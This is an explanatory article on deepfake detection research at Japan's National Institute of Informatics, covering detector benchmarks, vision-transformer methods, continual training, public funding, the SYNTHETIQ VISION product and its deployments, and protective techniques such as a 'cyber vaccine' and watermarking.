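On *Celeb-DF++*, averaging over each video's frames raised Capsule-Forensics to 75.4%, slightly above the 73.8% average for all 24 detectors. The best detector, Effort, reached 85.1%. Even ForAda, a method from 2025, fell from 95.7% on the older Celeb-DF to 75.1% on Celeb-DF++.

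The type of forgery mattered too. In the benchmark's tests, a version of Effort trained only on the original Celeb-DF face swaps scored above 90% on seven newer face-swapping methods but 48.8% on SadTalker, which makes talking faces.

### Fakes from circulation

Researchers made most of these test videos themselves. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead collected media that people had flagged as suspicious on social media or uploaded to TrueMedia.org, a free detection service. Their collection includes 45 hours of video and 1,975 images from 88 websites. They did not test any of the NII face detectors.

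They report that AUC fell by an average of 50% for open video detectors and 45% for image detectors, compared with results on the datasets in the detectors' original papers. The scores they list for the three video detectors imply a smaller fall of about 41%, from an average of 0.93 to 0.55, which is little better than chance.

Training on part of the new collection helped, bringing the best open video detector to 75% accuracy, close to the 78% of the best commercial one. Chandra and colleagues estimate that human forensic analysts would reach at least 90%. They based this on how often their own labellers agreed, after removing the items they could not decide on, so the estimate may be too high.

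Their error analysis also shows a limit of segmenting only faces. Before the extra training, the video detectors' accuracy was 31% lower on videos that mixed real and altered faces and 17.4% lower when the forger had changed something other than a face. The multi-task network could in principle mark one altered face among several, but it would miss a changed object because it processes only face crops.

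### Starting from a network that already knows pictures

The NII group later looked for a better starting point for its detectors. In *Exploring Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Deepfake Detection* (2024), Nguyen, Yamagishi and Echizen used large networks that others had trained on ordinary pictures without labels.

A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches, turns each into a vector, and passes the vectors through a series of blocks. In each block, an operation called attention updates every vector with a weighted mix of the others, so information from the mouth can affect the vector for the cheek. An extra vector, the class token, accumulates a summary of the whole image.

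Self-supervised training teaches a network from images without labels. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to fill in hidden patches of an image, and DINO learns to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same image. Both have to learn a lot about how images are structured, whereas a network trained only on "real" and "fake" labels can rely on a few quirks of its training set.

The team fine-tuned such networks on 100,000 real and fake faces. They either kept the pre-trained network fixed and trained a small classifier on its features, or also adjusted its last few blocks. Adjusting the blocks worked better. They tested the results on familiar kinds of forgery and on 4,500 images from an unfamiliar set. The fakes in that set came from diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, and from other programs that fill in part of a picture. These are some of the equal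 error rates:

| Network | Pre-training | Blocks adjusted | Familiar forgeries | Unseen forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2, a CNN | Labelled | 1 | 15.05% | 39.58% |
| DeiT III, a transformer | Labelled | 1 | 17.21% | 42.56% |
| MAE, a transformer | Self-supervised | 1 | 10.34% | 44.22% |
| DINOv2, a transformer | Self-supervised | 1 | 11.32% | 36.28% |
| MAE | Self-supervised | 15 | 6.88% | 37.56% |
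| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 11 | 5.63% | 27.61% |

DINOv2 was clearly the best, but its error rate still rose almost fivefold on unseen forgeries. The paper gives the change as 11.32% to 27.61%, but those figures come from two different versions of the network. The team also reset each network's threshold using labelled images from the unseen set, although this doesn't affect the equal error rate (EER).

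Self-supervision alone does not explain the result. DeiT III and MAE have similar architectures, and with one block adjusted, MAE did better than DeiT III on familiar forgeries but slightly worse on unseen ones. Nguyen and colleagues credit the stronger random changes made to DINOv2's training pictures. But DINOv2 was also trained on 142 million pictures, against 1.3 million for MAE, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

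Attention weights give a rough picture of which areas influenced the decision. After fine-tuning, DINOv2 concentrated on the forehead, eyes, nose and mouth, even for unseen forgeries. The team used this to explain why it missed fakes in which a method called Repaint-LDM had altered the hair. This explanation is incomplete, because the network caught 73.2% of Repaint-LDM's fakes but only 53.2% of those from a related method, Repaint-P2. Attention maps also can't replace a mask of the altered pixels. The team left locating forgeries with DINO to future work.

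Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025) took this approach further in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*. They trained only 0.03% of the parameters in three large pre-trained networks, using FaceForensics++ alone. The average AUC over 14 other datasets was 91.2% to 91.6% for whole videos. On *Celeb-DF++*, the three networks scored between 83.5% and 89.5%, up to four points above Effort's published result. They scored lower on DeepSpeak v2, another recent dataset, at 77.7% to 79.4%.

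They also found that pairing each fake with the real video it came from made detectors generalise better. Both videos show the same person and background, so the network has to learn the traces of the forgery.

A detector that does well on faces does not necessarily do well on other kinds of AI video. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FakeI2V-Bench*, tested eight video detectors on two face datasets and two general datasets, which included scenes such as landscapes and food. The best detector, FTCN, had an average AUC of 79.99%, but its scores ranged from 95.34% on one face dataset to 64.39% on one general dataset. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, FTCN had an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned image detectors on video frames and combined the frame scores, the best reached an average of 93.80%.

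### Updating a detector as new methods appear

Yermakov and colleagues acknowledge that their detector would need complete retraining as new forgery methods emerge. Fine-tuning only on the new fakes takes less computation, but the network can lose its ability to detect the old ones. In *Exploring Active Data Selection Strategies for Continuous Training in Deepfake Detection*, Furuhashi, Yamagishi, Nguyen, Echizen and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both problems by adding a small, automatically chosen share of the new data to the old training set.

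They first trained a CNN on ForgeryNet, a dataset with 15 forgery methods, using 163,200 real and 163,200 fake faces. They then assembled a pool of 400,000 real and fake images from other datasets, including FaceForensics++ and faces generated with Stable Diffusion. The update works in rounds:

1. The detector gives every image in the pool a confidence score.
2. The program moves the 10,000 images with the lowest confidence into the training set.
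3. The detector trains for three more passes over the enlarged set, old images included.
4. The updated detector scores the remaining pool, and the next round begins.

The detector outputs two raw numbers, one for "real" and one for "fake", before converting them into probabilities. The confidence score combines these numbers into a value close to the larger one, so it is high when the image strongly activates at least one class and low when it activates neither.

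The program looks for images unlike those the detector has learned from, even if the detector gives them a clear label. Suppose one image gives outputs of 8 and 7, and another gives 0.5 and −3. The first image's label is less certain, with a probability of 73% against 97% for the second. But the program selects the second image because its confidence score is lower, at about 0.5 compared with 8.3 for the first.

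Before any update, the detector had an EER of 2.1% on ForgeryNet images but 22.5% on a test set from mixed sources. After it added 15% of the pool, or 60,000 images, its EER on the mixed set fell to just under 2.5%. Each training pass took less than half as long as it would have with the whole pool.

Random selection also helped. It worked better than selection by confidence score in the first two rounds, but worse after that. Furuhashi and colleagues point out that they had balanced the pool in advance, which favoured random selection. In an unbalanced pool, random picks would mostly come from the most common methods. Selection by confidence score picked many Stable Diffusion images early on and few from KoDF, a Korean deepfake dataset, presumably because training on ForgeryNet had already prepared the detector for KoDF's methods.

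The system needs correct labels for the selected images. These are easy to get for public datasets or fakes that researchers generate themselves, but harder for suspicious videos from the internet. The team reports only a combined error rate after the updates, so it is unclear how much of the detector's original accuracy on ForgeryNet remained.

The test images were new to the detector, but they came from the same datasets as the pool. An EER of 2.5% therefore shows that the detector can detect new methods once it has labelled examples of them. Furuhashi and colleagues left tests on other kinds of data and on deepfakes in circulation to future work.

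## What has Japan funded, and where are the detectors used?

Public grants paid for much of this work. One of the earliest funded VoicePersonae, a voice research project that Yamagishi led from 2018 to 2023, and also supported the face detectors. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) provided the grant through CREST, a basic research programme. VoicePersonae aimed to clone speakers' voices accurately and to protect people from misuse of the clones. According to JST's *First Practical Application of Deep Fake Video Detection Technology in Japan* (2025), the researchers split into an attacking side and a defending side that competed.

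A second CREST project, FakeMedia, ran from December 2020 to March 2026 under Echizen. It dealt with infodemics, in which true and false information spreads online so fast that people can't tell which is which. In *インフォデミック時代におけるフェイクメディア克服の最前線*, slides from November 2024, Echizen divides fake media into near-perfect imitations of real media, material edited to sway opinion, and inputs designed to make AI systems fail. Some fake media can be made without AI. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, a photographer could use a telephoto lens to make a street look crowded. The project therefore also worked on neutralising fakes and helping people decide what to trust.

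JST's third grant went to Echizen in 2021 through A-STEP, a programme that helps move research into use. It was a trial grant for detecting AI-generated face video, and the team used it to turn the detectors into a software package. In July that year, Echizen also became director of NII's new Global Research Center for Synthetic Media, with Yamagishi as deputy director.

### SYNTHETIQ VISION

The team announced the package in September 2021 under the name SYNTHETIQ, later SYNTHETIQ VISION. Until then, a company that wanted to use the detectors needed staff who could operate several deep-learning systems. The new program was a web API, which other software can call over the internet. The announcement, NII's *AIにより生成されたフェイク顔映像を自動判定するプログラム SYNTHETIQ* (2021), cites MesoNet, Capsule-Forensics and the multi-task network as the underlying research but does not specify which network the program ran.

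Yasuda, Furuhashi and colleagues, in *その顔画像は偽物？*, a 2025 demonstration sheet whose title means "Is that face image fake?", describe a server that accepts requests and a separate process that works through a queue. Together with NII's diagrams of the system, this gives the following sequence:

1. The user's software uploads a video to the server.
2. The server stores the video and adds a request to the queue.
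3. The second process takes the request from the queue and runs the detector on the video.
4. It saves a score and a copy of the video marked with the result, and the user downloads both.

The two parts work independently, so the server can accept new uploads while the detector is processing earlier ones. By 2025, the team had developed a version that analyses a video frame by frame and reports which faces look fake and when.

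The first practical use came in January 2023, when NII announced that the internet company CyberAgent had adopted the program. CyberAgent's Digital Twin Label makes official 3D computer models of celebrities for advertisements and events, and the company wanted to detect deepfakes of the people it represents. NII's *AIが生成したフェイク顔映像を自動判定するプログラム「SYNTHETIQ VISION」をタレントのDeepfake映像検知に採用* (2023) calls this the first use in Japan of automatic fake-face detection in an existing service, based on the institute's own survey. Neither that announcement nor JST's later account reports how many fakes CyberAgent has found with the program, so they don't show how well it performs.

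Echizen's slides list another licence from 2022, for an unnamed Japanese company that wanted to detect deepfakes in online identity checks. Demand for such checks was also one reason NII advertised for a distribution partner in May 2023. NII's *国立情報学研究所によるフェイク顔映像の真贋自動判定プログラム「SYNTHETIQ VISION」のライセンス事業者を募集* (2023) offers a paid, non-exclusive licence, with the right to sublicense the program to other service providers. JStories' news article *As deepfake scams spread, a Japanese institute builds detectors to catch them* (2026) describes the program as open source and free to use, which conflicts with NII's licence terms. JStories may have confused the program with the research code that the group publishes.

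Echizen also lists broadcasters, social media platforms, police forces, and companies that hold online interviews or exams as possible users, but they are not known to be customers.

In April 2024, Yamagishi began a follow-up JST project called Personalia, funded for two fiscal years. According to NII's *About the project*, its purpose is to combine the methods from VoicePersonae, make them usable outside the laboratory and get them to more Japanese companies.

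### What "over 90%" leaves out

In their demonstration sheet, Yasuda and colleagues report that SYNTHETIQ VISION is over 90% accurate on their own evaluation data. They say it also works on people who were not in its training data, but only on faces.

That figure leaves out the share of fakes in the test set, the forgery methods, the amount of compression and the false alarm rate. False alarms matter a great deal when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 videos, of which 100 are fake, and the detector correctly classifies 90% of the fakes and 90% of the real videos. It catches 90 fakes but also flags 990 real videos, so only one flag in twelve is correct.

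DataGrid, a Japanese generative-AI company, led a project for Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications from July 2024 to March 2025. NII and Nagoya University developed the detectors, and two fact-checking bodies and the newspaper publisher Nikkei took part as trial users. The goal was a tool that could keep up with new generators and handle Japanese faces and speech, with 90% accuracy for each kind of media.

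The project's final report, DataGrid's *多様なメディアにおける最新のディープフェイクに追従した偽・誤情報検出技術の開発・実証* (2025), gives these results, all on the project's own test sets:

| Test material | Result |
|---|---|
| Faces, from older and current methods | 97% (100% minus the EER) |
| Faces, from major commercial generators | Over 98% accuracy |
| Disaster photographs with altered areas | 90.4% accuracy |
| Other general images, from three commercial tools | 89% accuracy |
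| Generated videos, from Sora, Veo 2 and others | 87% accuracy |

The team built the face detector on DINOv2, the pre-trained vision transformer that had done best in the group's earlier comparison, and trained it on fakes from nine generation methods. Both face results are well above the target. But DataGrid acknowledges that accuracy dropped on some generators released during the project year, so a detector that scores well on current tools may do worse on newer ones.

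The disaster test shows how much the training examples matter. The team used AI to alter part of each of 834 real disaster photographs, for example to make the damage look worse. An existing detector, MMFusion, classified 64.4% of the images correctly before fine-tuning on the disaster dataset and 90.4% afterward. At that point, the detector was suitable mainly for researchers and AI engineers.

Even an accurate deepfake detector cannot catch misinformation that uses real footage. After the Noto earthquake in January 2024, for example, people circulated footage of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami as if it were new. The project therefore added a search for earlier copies of an image and a reader for C2PA, a standard for signed records of who made a file and when. For suspected fakes, the tool gives a score from 0 to 100% and a written description of the likely generation method.

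### The national platform and SYNTHETIQ X

The detector is becoming part of a larger system. The K Program, a government programme for technologies important to economic security, funds two relevant projects. One is an anti-disinformation platform led by Fujitsu and commissioned by NEDO, a public agency for industrial technology. NEDO selected Fujitsu in July 2024, and nine organisations, including NII and the electronics company NEC, began joint work that October. NEDO's *偽情報の検知・評価・システム化に関する研究開発* lists a budget of 6 billion yen for 2024 to 2027.

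The platform has four main functions. It analyses text, images, video and sound for signs of manipulation, and it collects evidence about a claim in a graph of linked facts and sources. A large language model then checks that evidence for contradictions to help a person judge whether the claim is true. The platform also estimates how far a false claim could spread and how much harm it could do. A deepfake score is therefore only one of several pieces of evidence, which seems sensible given the Noto example. NII and NEC are responsible for detection, and Yamagishi presented that part at the launch.

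The partners planned to finish building the platform by March 2026, according to Fujitsu's *富士通と産学組織が9者で共創し、世界初の偽情報対策プラットフォームの構築を開始* (2024). JStories reports that they completed a prototype by mid-2025, are testing it first with fact-checkers and government offices, and plan to extend it to companies and newsrooms from fiscal 2026. The Cabinet Office's April 2026 outline, *偽情報分析に係る技術の開発*, shows development continuing into fiscal 2027.

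SYNTHETIQ VISION received a large update in June 2026. JStories reports that it can now detect fake disaster images as well as faces, and that it runs in the cloud, which lets it check large numbers of images quickly. The article gives no accuracy figure for the new version. The communications ministry's programme also continues. The ministry selected NEC for a third year in fiscal 2026, according to Cloud Watch's *NEC、AIによる偽・誤情報判別支援技術の実証を継続 総務省事業に3年連続採択* (2026).

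The other K Program project is SYNTHETIQ X, which JST funds under the heading of AI security. It was recruiting researchers for the Echizen and Yamagishi laboratories by January 2025. Unlike SYNTHETIQ VISION, which is a detector, it is a research platform with datasets of real and fake media and models for making, detecting and preventing fakes. NII's *SYNTHETIQ X* describes two aims. One is to determine whether AI made a fake and how the fake was made. The other is to stop third parties from collecting people's media without consent, altering it with AI or using it to train AI.

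### What Echizen and Yamagishi say about the threat

Echizen's 2024 slides focus on harm to the public. Some examples are frauds, such as a 2019 theft in which criminals used a fake voice to impersonate a company executive. But the main concern is that someone could deliberately cause an infodemic. Echizen cites the 2022 deepfake in which Ukraine's president appeared to call for surrender.

Yamagishi puts more weight on the impersonation of individuals. In *音声生成AI・ボイスクローンの悪用対策*, a July 2025 talk, Yamagishi describes attackers who use cloned voices on the phone, on social networks and against systems that identify people by voice. Yamagishi dates this concern to work on voice cloning at the University of Edinburgh between 2011 and 2013. The talk was about speech, which partly explains the difference from Echizen.

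Yamagishi and Echizen think that detectors need continual updates, because nobody can collect examples of forgery methods that do not exist yet. In the July 2025 talk, Yamagishi said that even a very robust detector will eventually need a rebuilt dataset and retraining. In *Detecting the Undetectable*, a 2025 keynote, he calls the time between a new method appearing and the next update a "zero-day attack period". Frequent updates shorten that period but cost more. He listed two unsolved problems: how to find out quickly which new tools the public is using, and how to make updates cheaper.

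Looking up similar examples could be an alternative to retraining the detector. Yamagishi's team tested this on the audio part of Deepfake-Eval-2024, the collection of suspicious media from social networks. Their speech detector had an EER of 27.76% without training on the collection. When it compared each recording with its nearest neighbours in a database of labelled examples, the EER fell to 14.78%, not far from the 12.52% it reached with fine-tuning. The method makes updates easier, but it still needs labelled examples of the new fakes.

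Yamagishi is fairly optimistic about detecting unfamiliar fakes. In the July 2025 talk, Yamagishi said that no one can collect every kind of synthetic speech, but researchers can collect huge quantities of natural speech. Yamagishi guesses that a network trained on natural speech may learn its limits well enough to detect speech that falls outside them.

Echizen sounds more doubtful. In 2024, Echizen asked whether automatic detection can cope reliably with so many forgery methods, and noted the resources needed to cover new ones without losing accuracy on the old. Echizen also describes a conflict between openness and security. Publishing training data and benchmarks makes a detector more accountable, but forgers could use them to design fakes that evade it. Echizen's project publishes datasets and programs, so it faces the same risk.

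### Protecting an image or voice in advance

The group's "cyber vaccine" is meant to make a deepfake reversible. *Cyber Vaccine for Deepfake Immunity* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), which Yamagishi and Echizen co-wrote, describes two networks trained for this. Before an image's owner publishes it, the "vaccinator" hides information about the face in the area around it. If someone later replaces the face, the "neutraliser" uses the hidden information to restore the original.

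Simulating every kind of deepfake during training would take too much computing, so the team used a single, harsher attack that masks the face. They reasoned that a network that can rebuild a masked face should also cope with a face that a forger has swapped or reenacted. Chang and colleagues report that the method worked against both kinds of forgery and various kinds of image corruption.

The vaccine cannot protect pictures already online, and it does not stop anyone from making or sharing a fake. It also seems to protect the scene more than the person. If a forger takes someone's face from a vaccinated photograph and puts it into an unprotected video, the area around the face comes from the video and holds no hidden information.

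Echizen's slides present a second kind of advance protection, which adds a pattern to a person's clothing in a photograph so that software fails to detect the person. This could prevent the automated collection and identification of pictures of people, one of the problems SYNTHETIQ X is meant to address.

Yamagishi proposed anonymising voice recordings in the July 2025 talk. A program separates a recording into its words, its intonation and a set of numbers that describe the speaker's voice. It then averages those numbers with other speakers' and rebuilds the recording, so that the words remain but the voice no longer identifies the speaker. Stronger privacy makes the recording less useful for tasks such as training speech recognition.

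Both researchers also see a role for watermarks, hidden signals that mark a file as AI-generated. In 2024, Echizen expressed hope for them but noted various problems. In July 2025, Yamagishi estimated that watermarking was about as accurate as deepfake detection. Only a company's decoder can read its watermark, so Yamagishi sees watermarking mainly as a way for a company to prove that someone misused its product. In the later keynote, Yamagishi proposed combining the two approaches in a system that would read the watermark if there is one and look for acoustic traces of the generation method if an attacker has removed it.
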